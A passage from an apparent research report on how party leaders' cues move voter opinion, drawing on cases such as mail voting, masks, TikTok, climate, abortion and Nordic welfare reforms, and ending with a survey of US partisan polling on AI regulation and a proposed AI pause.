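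The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. In April 2020, the gap was 23 points on Lockhart and her colleagues' question about a national law and 27 on an AP-NORC question about absentee voting during an outbreak. Gallup (2020) found a gap of 43 points that month on an absentee ballot question, with 83% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans in favor. Gallup's gap was 17 points larger than Pew's from 2018, but part of that difference came from the wording.

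#### How much of it was Trump

The pandemic is the obvious alternative explanation. Clinton, Lapinski and colleagues surveyed registered voters in April and May 2020 for *Trumped by Trump?* (2020) and found that support for mail voting fell sharply in both parties over six weeks. Republicans became less worried about catching the virus, and those who weren't worried also turned more strongly against mail voting. The decline in worry would have reduced Republican support even if Trump had never mentioned mail voting.

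I expect that to explain only part of the fall, because other evidence suggests worry about the virus mattered little. In AP-NORC's *Voting in the Time of the Coronavirus* (2020), people who were more worried were no more likely to favor new ways of voting. Reduced worry also doesn't easily explain why Republicans were less favorable in June 2020, during the pandemic, than in 2018, before it began.

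Lockhart and colleagues found another possible cause of the gap when they showed some people scientists' projections of how the outbreak would develop. Reading a projection made Democrats 7.5 points more likely to want to vote by mail and had no clear effect on Republicans, who tend to trust scientists less. The same news could therefore push the parties apart without any new cue about voting. But the projections had the largest effect in April and less effect as the gap grew, so distrust of experts doesn't explain the later growth well.

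The timing and volume of Trump's messages fit the decline better. He posted about mail voting 15 times during Clinton and colleagues' study, including 11 times while the second survey was under way, according to Election Law Blog. Leaders probably caused most of the 10-point increase in the gap between April and June, and an unknown share of the earlier gap.

Trump did this even though his party was not united. In April, as Courthouse News reported, Republican officials in Ohio and Nebraska were urging people to vote by mail, and his own campaign promoted mail ballots in some places. Experience with voting early or absentee may have made some voters less receptive to his message. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats Move Further Apart in Views of Voting Access* (2021), 52% of Republicans who had voted early or absentee in 2020 supported letting everyone do so, compared with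 22% of those who had voted in person on Election Day. But Republicans who already liked the idea were also more likely to vote that way.

### COVID-19 precautions in 2020

Precautions against the virus divided the parties even sooner, though it is harder to say what part leaders played. Research cited in *Should I vote-by-mail or in person?* found that messages from politicians and news outlets had polarized by March 2020 and stayed that way through the election. The clearest single cue came on April 3, when Trump announced that federal health officials recommended wearing cloth masks in public and said he didn't expect to wear one himself.

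In early June, Pew Research Center found that 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had regularly worn a mask in stores in the previous month. Few Americans in either party had worn masks before the pandemic, so the 23-point gap had presumably opened in two or three months.

Democrats and Republicans also differed in many other ways that spring. The first wave of infections was worst in and around New York and other large cities, where Democrats are concentrated and local mask rules were often stricter. A Democrat in Brooklyn and a Republican in rural Nebraska might have behaved differently even if both had ignored every politician. We therefore can't attribute the June gap to Trump alone, and the polls don't show how much of it was due to him.

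The gap then shrank. Trump wore a mask in public in July and called it patriotic. By early August, 92% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans were regularly wearing one in stores, a gap of 16 points. But large retailers and many states had begun to require masks in the same weeks, and infections had spread across the South. Some people may also have worn a mask because stores required it, without thinking masks were a good idea. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a leader can undo a division by changing his message.

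Slothuus compares the United States with Denmark, where parties across the spectrum agreed on restrictions and voters of all parties largely supported them. He thinks this agreement kept the Danish public from dividing as Americans did. That fits Zaller's mainstream pattern, but the comparison is loose because the two countries had different outbreaks and different levels of trust in government.

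### The TikTok ban after Trump changed sides

Trump publicly reversed his position on banning TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, so the proposed ban may seem like an ideal test of how quickly voters follow a party leader. He tried to ban the app as president in 2020, but on March 7, 2024, he opposed a bill that would force its Chinese parent company to sell it. A House committee had unanimously approved the bill hours earlier, and President Biden supported it (Axios, *Inside Trump's TikTok flip-flop*, 2024).

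Support for a TikTok ban had been falling before he spoke. Pew Research Center found that Republican support dropped from 60% in March 2023 to 50% that fall (Sun Journal), while Republican leaders were campaigning for a ban. Democratic support fell from 43% (All Global News, *TikTok Ban Losing Support*) to 29% (NewsNation, *Support for TikTok ban declining among US adults*). Something other than party cues evidently lowered support in both parties.

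By early 2025, 39% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats supported a TikTok ban, according to Net Influencer's *Support for TikTok ban down 16 percent in two years*. Republican support had therefore fallen about as much in the year and a half around Trump's reversal as in the preceding half year. Those numbers alone are little evidence that he affected it.

Comparing Republicans with Democrats makes Trump's influence more plausible. During 2023, support for a ban fell by 10 points among Republicans and 14 among Democrats. Between fall 2023 and early 2025, it fell by 11 points among Republicans and rose by one among Democrats. If Republican support would otherwise have changed as Democratic support did, Trump's new position lowered it by up to 12 points. That assumption is doubtful, because Democrats had their own reasons to change their minds. Their support rose between summer 2024 and early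 2025, when a ban would have embarrassed a Republican president who had promised to save the app.

TikTok also campaigned against a ban by urging its users to contact Congress, and members' offices received a flood of calls. In early 2025, 12% of TikTok users supported a ban, compared with 45% of non-users. As a ban became a real prospect, some Americans may simply have realized they would lose an app they liked.

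The leaders never split along party lines. When Trump came out against the TikTok ban, he opposed most Republicans in Congress as well as Biden. He also told an interviewer that he still considered TikTok a threat to national security, according to The New York Times' *How Donald Trump Went From Backing a TikTok Ban to Backing Off*. Republicans who wanted to follow their party could have found leaders on either side. This narrowed the party gap, since Republicans had favored a ban more than Democrats had, and left a third of people unsure, according to Pew Research Center (2025).

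### Climate change

On climate change, the parties' voters moved apart over a decade or more. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, roughly three-quarters of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans thought so, a gap of more than 30 points. The gap grew by an average of about 3 points a year, compared with 10 points in nine weeks for the mail voting law.

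The leaders split gradually. In July 1997 senators from both parties voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries from commitments. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that followed, in 2001. But the Republican senator John McCain kept proposing limits on emissions and still supported them as the party's presidential candidate in 2008. A Republican voter who read about the subject during those years would have found prominent Republicans on both sides.

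In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula measured how often news coverage of climate change carried messages from each party's politicians and compared this with public opinion over time. Democrats' messages were more common, and Republican skepticism tended to grow after them. Republicans seem to have learned which side they were on largely by noticing that Democrats were on the other. This resembles the repulsion Nicholson found in his experiments, and it means a party gap can open before a party's own leaders have settled on a position.

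When opinion changes slowly, causes other than party leaders have time to affect it. Between 1997 and 2008, the scientific evidence for climate change grew stronger, Al Gore released a well-known film about it, and conservative television and radio reached more people. Some of these causes were also party cues, such as the film, since Gore had been the Democratic candidate for president, but others weren't. Some people also changed parties in those years. Leaders probably had much to do with the direction of the change, but nobody can estimate their effect in points as Slothuus and Bisgaard could.

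### Abortion and the theory of issue evolution

Opinion on abortion took even longer to divide by party. In 1975, two years after the Supreme Court established a national right to abortion, Gallup found that about a fifth of Democrats and a fifth of Republicans wanted abortion to be legal under any circumstances. By the early 2020s, more than half of Democrats and about a tenth of Republicans did.

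Party leaders were fairly clearly split on abortion by 1980, when the Republican platform called for a constitutional amendment against it and the Democratic platform supported Roe v. Wade. In *Abortion: Evidence of an Issue Evolution* (1997), Greg Adams compared votes in Congress with national surveys over about two decades and found that members of Congress moved apart first. Among voters, Republicans were slightly more favorable to abortion rights than Democrats in the 1970s. That order reversed only in the later 1980s, most of a decade after the 1980 platforms.

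Adams was testing a theory from Edward Carmines and James Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989), which used race as its main case. They argue that most issues never change who belongs to which party, and that the few that do go through several steps. Politicians take distinct positions, and party activists sort themselves accordingly. Ordinary voters then notice a difference between the parties, start to care about it, and bring their party and opinion into line. Carmines and Stimson expected the divide between the parties to jump noticeably at a critical moment, then grow more slowly for years. On race, that moment came in 1964, when the Republican candidate for president, Barry Goldwater, opposed the Civil Rights Act.

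Part of the slow growth comes from people entering and leaving the electorate. A young voter who first chooses a party in 1995 can take its position on abortion as given, whereas someone who became a Democrat in 1950 joined for other reasons. News coverage can't speed up this turnover. Slothuus and colleagues point out that work like Carmines and Stimson's describes how the structure of opinion shifts over years and doesn't measure how a party's position affects opinion in a particular debate.

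Leaders also account for less of the sorting on abortion because many voters changed their party loyalty instead of their opinion, as Levendusky's panel showed. Organized groups had also pushed the parties apart first, as Zaller later stressed, so some of the apparent influence of leaders on voters was organized voters influencing leaders.

### Why some gaps opened faster

A famous speaker isn't enough to make opinion sort quickly. Denmark's prime minister led the fast change there, and President Trump led the one on mail voting in 2020. But opinion sorted more slowly after Ronald Reagan ran for president against abortion rights in 1980 and after President Bush rejected the Kyoto treaty, though voters knew both men well. It also sorted more slowly after Trump changed his position on TikTok in 2024, when he was about as famous as he had been in 2020.

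Party unity helps explain some of the differences in speed. The Danish governing parties were united, whereas Republicans were divided for years on climate change, and both parties had many dissenters on abortion in the 1970s and 1980s. Trump disagreed with most Republicans in Congress about TikTok. Mail voting is the exception, since support among Republican voters fell quickly while several Republican governors were still recommending it. Trump may have overcome this division by speaking far more often and more forcefully than the governors did.

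Of the possible explanations, the amount of news coverage fits these cases best. Both Danish proposals dominated the news for weeks, and mail voting was in the news daily before an election in which every voter had to decide how to cast a ballot. Climate change was in the news only occasionally. Heavy coverage should speed up the learning that Lenz described. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because abortion received plenty of attention over the years and the TikTok bill also had a burst of coverage.

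A sudden reversal also gives voters something new to learn. In Denmark, voters whose parties had reversed moved by 17 points in a few weeks, while left-wing voters, whose parties had opposed the cuts all along, barely moved on unemployment benefits. How firmly leaders reverse seems to matter too. After the 2011 Danish election, the Social Democrats and their allies took office and reluctantly carried out the early retirement reform they had attacked. Support for cuts among left-wing voters rose by only 6 points, just short of statistical significance. Trump's mixed message on TikTok may have had a weak effect for the same reason.

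The fast and slow cases also differ in how settled people's views were before the parties took sides. Stephen Pettigrew, one of Clinton's co-authors, said that few Americans had thought much about mail voting until 2020. Many people's views on abortion rest on religious or moral convictions formed long before their party took a side. In this respect, an AI pause is much closer to mail voting.

Seven cases are too few to tell five explanations apart, especially when several of them tend to occur together. The measured time also depends on the starting date. Abortion took about 15 years to divide the parties' voters in the expected direction if we count from the Supreme Court's decision, but less than ten if we count from the 1980 platforms. Researchers are more likely to study a dispute in which opinion moved, so the list probably leaves out splits among leaders that voters ignored.

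A firmer statement from Trump on pausing AI would be news only to Republicans who hadn't yet learned his position. A decision by the Democratic leadership as a whole to support a pause would be a bigger change. The Danish cases suggest that it could move Democratic voters within weeks if the leaders meant it and news outlets covered it heavily. How quickly Republican voters moved would depend more on how often Trump raised the subject and whether other Republicans repeated what he said.

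In the table, a negative party gap means Republicans were more supportive. For Denmark, the gap is the share of government voters minus the share of left-wing voters. Figures for climate change and abortion are approximate.

| Case | Gap before | Gap after | Change in gap | Time between polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits, Denmark | 43 (April 2010) | 59 (June 2010) | +16 | 2 months |
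| Early retirement, Denmark | 33 (June 2010) | 55 (January 2011) | +22 | 7 months |
| National law on absentee voting (Lockhart and colleagues) | 23 (April 2020) | 33 (June 2020) | +10 | 2 months |
| Early and absentee voting (Daniller) | 26 (October 2018) | 46 (April 2021) | +20 | 2½ years |
| Wearing masks in stores | 23 (June 2020) | 16 (August 2020) | −7 | 2 months |
| TikTok ban | −21 (fall 2023) | −9 (early 2025) | +12 | about 1½ years |
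| Effects of global warming have begun | about 0 (late 1990s) | over 30 (2008) | over +30 | about 10 years |
| Abortion legal under any circumstances | about 0 (1975) | over 40 (early 2020s) | over +40 | over 45 years |

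## When voters do not follow

Even where opinion quickly aligned with party, as on the Danish welfare cuts and American mail voting, many voters kept their own view. Voters may resist a party cue because they already disagree with it, would lose money under the policy, or care strongly about the issue. They may also feel little attachment to the party, or its leaders may disagree with one another.

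### Existing opinions

A cue from a party leader can raise support only among voters who don't already agree with it. If *s* is the share of a party's voters who already agree, and *c* is the share of the others who switch, support rises by *c*(1 − *s*). If 90% of the party's voters already agree, support can rise by at most 10 points. If only 10% agree, it could in theory rise by 90 points, but when that many voters disagree, they probably have reasons for their view, so *c* may be small.

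Finland offered a rare test in December 2020, when its center-left government went ahead with two reforms within days of each other, one unpopular with its voters and one popular. The unpopular reform would abolish the "retirement tube", which let older workers who lost their jobs collect earnings-related unemployment benefits until they could retire. Before the 2019 election, the leaders of almost every party in parliament had promised to keep the tube. The popular reform raised the age of compulsory schooling from 16 to 18.

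Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2023), in *Putting partisan influence into political context*, had asked voters about both ideas that September, without knowing that the government would act. More than 70% of government voters then opposed the benefit cut, and more than 75% supported longer schooling. The researchers interviewed the same people again in February 2021. The table shows what share of each group of voters changed sides.

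| Reform | Voters | From opposing to supporting | From supporting to opposing | Net change in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit cut | Government | 21% | 4% | +17 points |
| Benefit cut | Opposition | 13% | 7% | +6 points |
| Longer schooling | Government | 10% | 3% | +7 points |
| Longer schooling | Opposition | 9% | 11% | −2 points |

Government voters moved mostly toward their parties on both reforms. If their answers had merely been unstable, about as many would have switched in each direction, as happened among opposition voters on schooling. After subtracting the change among opposition voters, the shift was about 11 points on the unpopular reform and 9 on the popular one. The parties therefore moved opinion about as far on a policy their voters disliked as on one they liked.

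Almost a third of the government voters who had opposed the cut switched, compared with 42% of those who had opposed longer schooling. Support rose more for the cut because it started with far more opponents. Most government voters still opposed the cut in February.

The second questionnaire told everyone that parliament had approved the reforms and asked what they thought of the decision. Some people may accept whatever seems settled, which could explain part of the movement toward the cut among opposition voters. But the National Coalition, a large opposition party, also supported the cut, so some opposition voters had a cue from their own party. If they followed it, the 11 points would understate the effect of the government parties' cue.

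Peterson (2019) found a similar limit in *The Scope of Partisan Influence on Policy Opinion*, which used survey experiments on policies that differed from party supporters' initial views. Cues from their own party's politicians modestly raised support for these policies, but how far a policy was from voters' views had a larger effect. The cues did not change voters' underlying preferences.

Suppose a voter wants a minimum wage of $12 and her party proposes $20. Her party's endorsement may make her more willing to accept $20, but she would still prefer $12. She might also prefer a $14 proposal that no party had endorsed to her own party's $20 proposal. A pollster who asked only about the $20 bill would then overestimate how far her party had changed her mind.

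Chong and Mullinix found that cues had less effect on policies that are easy to place as liberal or conservative. Finnish voters presumably recognized a benefit cut as a right-wing policy, but many on the left came to accept it.

*Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* (Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, 2025), a later paper on the same panel, reports that support for the cut rose by 17 to 22 points among voters of four of the five government parties, but by only 6 points among voters of the Left Alliance, the party furthest to the left. The smaller rise suggests some resistance on principle, but government voters who called themselves left-wing did not move significantly less than those in the center.

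### A personal stake

People might follow their party on issues that barely affect them but think for themselves when their own income is at risk. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *Party over Pocketbook?*, tested this during a pay dispute between Danish public employees and their employers in spring 2018. Local Government Denmark, which represents the country's municipalities, threatened to lock out 250,000 employees. Its chairman, a Liberal mayor, announced the lockout, and a Social Democratic mayor succeeded him the next day, so the researchers could truthfully link the employers' position to either party.

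The survey covered 1,628 public employees at the height of the dispute. Of these, 58% expected the outcome to affect their finances at least to some degree, and about three-quarters were following the talks closely. Some employees saw no party cue, while others read that either the Social Democrats or the Liberals backed the employers on the lockout, pay, lunch breaks and teachers' hours.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is full support for the unions, Social Democratic voters averaged 0.80 without a cue, 0.72 if they read that their own party backed the employers, and 0.84 if they read that the Liberals did. Liberal voters moved less, from 0.70 without a cue to 0.66 if they read that their own party backed the employers, a difference that could be due to chance. The effects were about the same size among employees who expected the outcome to affect them financially.

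For comparison, Slothuus and Bisgaard cite an experiment on 48 issues in which party cues made people about 8 points more likely to agree with their party. The cues in the pay dispute had at least as large an effect, which is strong evidence that a personal stake does not make people immune to cues.

But hardly any of the employees moved past the midpoint to the employers' side. Among Social Democratic voters who read that the Liberals backed the employers, 32% gave the unions complete or nearly complete support on every question, compared with 9% of those who read that their own party backed the employers. Slothuus and Bisgaard conclude that the cue softened the most extreme demands but didn't lead people to oppose their own interests.

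These employees may have stayed on the unions' side because they favored the unions so strongly to begin with, rather than because they had money at stake. Their average opinion started at 0.80, so a cue three times as strong would still have left it above the midpoint. An ordinary cue would rarely reverse such one-sided opinion, even among people with no money at risk.

The Finnish panel gave a similar result for the size of the shift. Nemčok and colleagues compared employed people aged 55 to 63, who could one day have needed the benefit, with everyone else and found no substantial difference in how far their opinions moved. This is a less demanding test than the Danish one, because few people in secure jobs expect to lose them shortly before retirement.

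### Caring about the issue

People who care about an issue have usually thought about it more and can more easily recall reasons for their view. For *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope asked 978 Americans how much they cared about each of 20 issues in the weeks before the November 2018 election, then asked them for their positions just after it. For each question, they randomly told people that Trump took the liberal side, told them that he took the conservative side, or did not mention him.

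They scored support for the liberal position as 1, uncertainty as 0 and opposition as −1. The table shows how far each cue moved Republicans, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| How much the person cared | Trump takes the liberal side | Trump takes the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.32 to the left (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.06 to the right (−0.08 to 0.20) |
| Very much | 0.22 to the left (0.13 to 0.31) | 0.18 to the right (0.10 to 0.27) |

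When people cared about an issue, a cue that went against their party's usual position had about 30% less effect on them, and a cue in line with that position had roughly three times the effect. Zaller's model predicts a similar pattern for politically aware people.

But the evidence for this is weak. The intervals overlap widely, and people rated an issue as not at all important only 3% of the time. Barber and Pope also couldn't assign how much people cared about an issue. Those who cared more tended to know more about politics and to be stronger partisans, and either could explain the difference.

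Even at face value, caring about an issue also only weakly protects voters against following their leader. Republicans who cared very much still moved by 0.22, or 11% of the scale, toward a liberal position because Trump held it. Barber and Pope found no effect from an issue's general prominence, which they tested by replacing each person's own rating with the average rating across the public.

### Leaders who disagree

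A voter who sees prominent members of her party on both sides of an issue can keep her own view and still feel loyal. This may explain why voters divided slowly by party on climate change and abortion. But American experiments suggest that the explanation may not hold when the party has one dominant leader.

*Voters follow their leaders despite what other party elites say and do* (Agadjanian 2020) reports an experiment from early 2018 with nearly 2,500 Americans. Republicans read about a fictional liberal infrastructure bill, and Democrats read about a fictional conservative free-trade bill. Half of each party's supporters read that their leader, Trump or Obama, backed the bill. Within each half, some read that their party's members of Congress opposed the bill, some read many unfavorable details about it, and the rest read neither.

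Republicans followed Trump about as closely whether or not Republicans in Congress opposed him. Opposition from Democrats in Congress weakened Obama's influence, though he still moved opinion considerably. The other Democrats may have had more weight because Obama had been out of office for a year by then. Unfavorable details barely weakened either leader's cue, even among Republicans who disliked big government. But in larger experiments, Tappin and McKay found that information does weaken cues, so the effect may depend on which facts people receive.

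A real dispute later that year had a similar result. In April 2018, 31% of Republicans supported withdrawing American troops from Syria, and 35% opposed it. Trump suddenly ordered a withdrawal in December, and within days 55% of Republicans supported it and 28% were opposed. Most Republican senators then fought the decision for a month, but afterward 56% of Republicans still supported withdrawal and 27% were opposed.

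Agadjanian thinks this confirms that other Republicans can't check Trump's influence. The stable numbers after December support that, but the earlier increase is weaker evidence. Support rose by 24 points while opposition fell by only 7, and the other 17 points came from people who had been unsure. Trump seems to have given an opinion to many Republicans who lacked one, while most of the original opponents may have stayed opposed. The two polls were also eight months apart, and the war had changed between them.

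Republican leaders split again in December 2020, over pandemic relief. Trump wanted to send people $2,000 checks, and Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, preferred $600. Loepp and Kelly (2021), in *Experiment shows Republicans' fealty to Trump overrides their desire for stimulus money*, found that loyalty to Trump mattered more to Republicans than the money did. Polls alone couldn't have separated loyalty from desire for the money, because Trump also backed the larger check in the actual dispute.

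This research contains few, if any, clear cases of most Republican voters rejecting Trump's position. Where resistance does appear, it is partial. On mail voting, for example, a minority of Republican voters has disagreed with him for years. Zaller's point that leaders stay quiet when they expect voters to refuse may help explain why majority rejection is hard to find.

### A party that gave way

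In Norway, a party reversed its position and its voters seemed to follow only a little. The Center Party had included a national ban on street begging in its platform since 2009. In January 2015, Norway's minority government, which needed the party's votes, proposed such a ban. The proposal would also have punished people who helped organized beggars, and many Norwegians saw this as an attack on kindness. After two weeks of intense debate, the Center Party withdrew its support.

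*Do Voters Follow?* (Nordø 2021) uses a panel survey of people interviewed a few months before the reversal and again five weeks after. Support for a ban fell by about 10% of the answer scale among Center Party voters, but it also fell by 7% among voters of the two governing parties, which still wanted the ban. Only the difference, about 3% of the scale, could be a response to the Center Party's new position, and it could easily be due to chance.

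This is weak evidence that voters ignored their party. The sample contained only 71 Center Party voters, and a rough 95% interval for the party's effect runs from −4% to 9% of the scale. The upper end is about as large as the effect of a typical cue in an experiment. The survey question asked whether begging should be prohibited in Norway and did not mention the bill, so a Center Party voter could have agreed with the party that the bill was bad and still wanted begging banned. The party had also sent a mixed message, because it had voted the previous year to let municipalities ban begging.

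The fall in support among the governing parties' voters is better evidence that leaders' influence has limits. Between November 2013 and March 2015, as news coverage increased, support for a ban dropped by 11% of the scale among voters of the parties that had originally backed it, and by 16% among voters of the others. Party cues may account for the extra 5 points, but they can't explain why people turned against a policy their own leaders were defending. Nordø thinks the public debate, with its emphasis on compassion, probably moved both groups. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro called such groups "parallel publics", because they move in the same direction in response to the same information.

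An American experiment on 24 issues makes this explanation more convincing. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports that arguments and evidence persuaded people just as well when their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the other side. The leader's cue can still have its own effect. If an argument moves a voter two steps one way and her leader's cue moves her three steps the other way, she ends up one step closer to her leader's position.

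This result conflicts with the earlier finding by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus that people mostly ignore the strength of arguments once the parties seem far apart. The newer experiment probably deserves more weight because it covered 24 issues, while theirs covered two.

### Weak ties to a party

Loose supporters have less reason to defend whatever their party does. But they also tend to know less about its positions and hold milder opinions, so they can move further when they do hear a cue. The Finnish panel suggests that which tendency is stronger depends on the policy. The table shows how far government voters moved toward each reform, as a share of the answer scale.

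| Reform | Strongly attached voters | Weakly attached voters |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit cut (unpopular) | 15% | 7% |
| Longer schooling (popular) | 7% | 14% |

Nemčok and colleagues argue that strong supporters worked harder to justify a policy they had disliked. On schooling, the parties had held their position for years, so strong supporters probably already knew it, while weaker supporters noticed it only when the government acted. The explanation for schooling is a form of pretreatment.

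The researchers measured attachment only in the second interview, after the reforms. Voters angry about the benefit cut might have reported feeling less close to their party because of it, which would make weak supporters look more resistant than they were. The same bias can't explain the schooling result, because voters who had warmed to that reform would, if anything, have reported feeling closer to their party.

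People with no party are harder to study. The Finnish researchers left out 549 of the 1,701 people who answered twice, because they didn't vote, named no party or had changed their preference. Matthews criticized Lenz's panels for a similar omission. Independents who lean toward a party may behave like its weaker supporters, but we can't learn much about other independents from most studies of cues. Nor can we learn much about people who rarely follow politics, because experimenters give everyone the cue, including people who might not otherwise hear it.

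Some people who don't follow a leader may skip the party's primaries instead. Research described by Washington University in St. Louis found that Republicans who backed Nikki Haley, Ron DeSantis or Vivek Ramaswamy for president in 2024 were significantly less likely than other Republicans to take part in the 2026 primaries. Dan Butler, a political scientist at the university, suggests that they may dislike the party's direction or feel less attached to it. Their absence makes the remaining primary voters look more loyal to Trump, even if nobody has adopted his views.

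### Which limits hold up

Voters' existing opinions are the best-supported limit on party leaders' influence, but they restrict where opinion ends up more than how far it moves. The Finnish parties shifted their voters on an unpopular cut without winning a majority of them, and Peterson's experiments also show how much a policy's distance from voters' views matters. Good evidence also shows that arguments can move people against their own leader's position, although the leader's cue may cancel some of that movement.

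There is weaker evidence that voters resist party cues on issues they care about. It comes mainly from one study, in which people who cared about an issue were somewhat less influenced by a cue that broke with the party's usual position, but no less influenced by one that fit it. Having a personal stake in an issue doesn't seem to reduce the effect of a cue at all. It may still stop people from switching sides completely, but nobody has separated that from the effect of starting with a strong opinion.

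The evidence on divided leaders varies with who dissents. Dissenting Republican legislators did not weaken Trump's influence on voters, either in the experiment or over Syria, so party unity may matter less to how fast voters divide by party than the slow cases suggest. Dissent is more likely to keep voters from following their leaders in a party no single leader dominates, and the result for Democrats is slight evidence of this. Weak attachment to a party plausibly limits leaders' influence on people who have no party or never hear the leaders' position, but it can raise or lower that influence among a party's looser supporters.

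## American opinion on AI by party before September 2026

Where each party's voters start partly determines how far a split among leaders could move opinion on an AI pause. Before September 2026, the gap between the parties varied a great deal with the question asked. Democrats were 29 points more likely than Republicans to say that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. But Democrats and Republicans agreed at almost the same rate that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it.

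### Worry about AI

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned. Anderson and Bishop report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) that by June 2025 this had changed to 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, in a survey of 5,023 adults.

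Democratic concern rose 20 points from 31% in 2021, and 15 of those points came by 2023, while Joe Biden was president. So most of the rise can't be a reaction to Trump's return to office. Republican concern fell 9 points later, which fits the timing of his return better. Republicans may have noticed that Trump was enthusiastic about AI, or they may worry less about a new technology when their own party is in charge.

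Democrats seem to have become the more worried party during the following year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, found in March 2026 that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. The shares who were very or somewhat concerned were 89% and 78%, so about half of the 21-point gap is a difference in how strongly people worried.

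Quinnipiac's results differ from Pew's partly because Quinnipiac didn't ask people to weigh concern against excitement and, unlike Pew, didn't group people who lean toward a party with its members. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters that used a question closer to Pew's, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The poll comes from *AI Toplines* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors a cautious approach to AI.

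Other pollsters found signs of the same change. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI was 7 points higher than two years earlier, and 10 points higher among Democrats (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). In the Axios Harris poll of May 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

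The parties differed much less in their concern about human extinction. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2 and found that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Democrats' greater worry about AI in 2026 therefore probably had more to do with its other effects.

### Four months in one panel

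The Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel shows no widening of the gap between the parties in 2026. It is the best check on whether the gap was still growing, as it might have been if Democrats had only recently become the more worried party. Between spring and summer, the gap narrowed slightly on regulation, on local data centers, and on whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be negative. The share expecting a negative impact fell from 45% to 41% among Democrats and from 38% to 36% among Republicans.

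All three changes are well within the margin of error, so slow sorting is still possible. The gap in strong opposition to data centers grew from 13 points to 18, because strong opposition rose faster among Democrats than among Republicans. But the two parties moved in the same direction on every question, as voters did in Norway's debate over begging. The share of Republicans who thought government was regulating AI about the right amount fell from 38% to 31% while their own party held the White House.

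### Regulation and the government's record

Most Republicans wanted more regulation. In the spring YouGov survey, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said AI should be somewhat or much more regulated, a 6-point gap. The AI Policy Institute found a 5-point gap when it asked people to choose between mandatory safety measures and no regulation of AI systems. In May, Fox News (2026) found a 6-point gap, with 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans giving priority to protecting the public interest.

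The gap was several times larger when pollsters asked about the government's record. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and the gaps on a similar question from the Annenberg center were 22 and 24 points. A Democrat who says the government has done too little is criticizing Trump's administration as well as asking for rules, and a Republican may hesitate to criticize it. Republicans were also more likely to give Quinnipiac no opinion (18%, compared with 6% of Democrats).

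GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, warns that results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question. The AI Policy Institute, for example, asked two questions about safety tests. One described testing that the federal government had already arranged with AI companies, which 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported. The other described a bill in Congress that would require tests, which 72% of each party supported. Neither question named Trump, but Democrats may have been reluctant to endorse something his administration was doing. This evidence is only suggestive, because the questions differed in other ways and the 9-point gap between the parties on the first question is within its margin of error of about 10 points.

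Republicans and Democrats also differed over whom they trusted to regulate AI. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union. A year later, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans doubted that the US government would regulate AI effectively. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports a similar pattern, with Democrats doubtful and Republicans divided.

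Pew found in both 2024 and 2026 that 59% of Americans doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but the parties moved in opposite directions. The share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, so the gap between them grew from 1 point to 12.

The Axios Harris poll, which scores companies' reputations, found a similar shift. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Its competitor Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point in 2026, after angering the Trump administration by refusing to lift limits on the use of its AI for surveillance and weapons. These results are consistent with Republicans judging AI companies partly by how they get along with Trump, but two companies are too few to establish this.

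### Controlling, pausing or banning advanced AI

The parties agreed most closely on controlling AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them. But the pollsters asked only whether people agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements without hearing a counterargument or an alternative.

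The same people divided more when they had to choose between policies. One option, close to an AI pause, would have banned building AI more powerful than today's until research proved it would be safe. Given a choice between this ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, but only 26% and 18% chose it over mandatory safety measures.

National polls on a pause had found majority support for at least a year. In summer 2025, the polling firm Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% were in favor, 16% against and 17% unsure. The question mentioned experts but gave no cue about either party's position.

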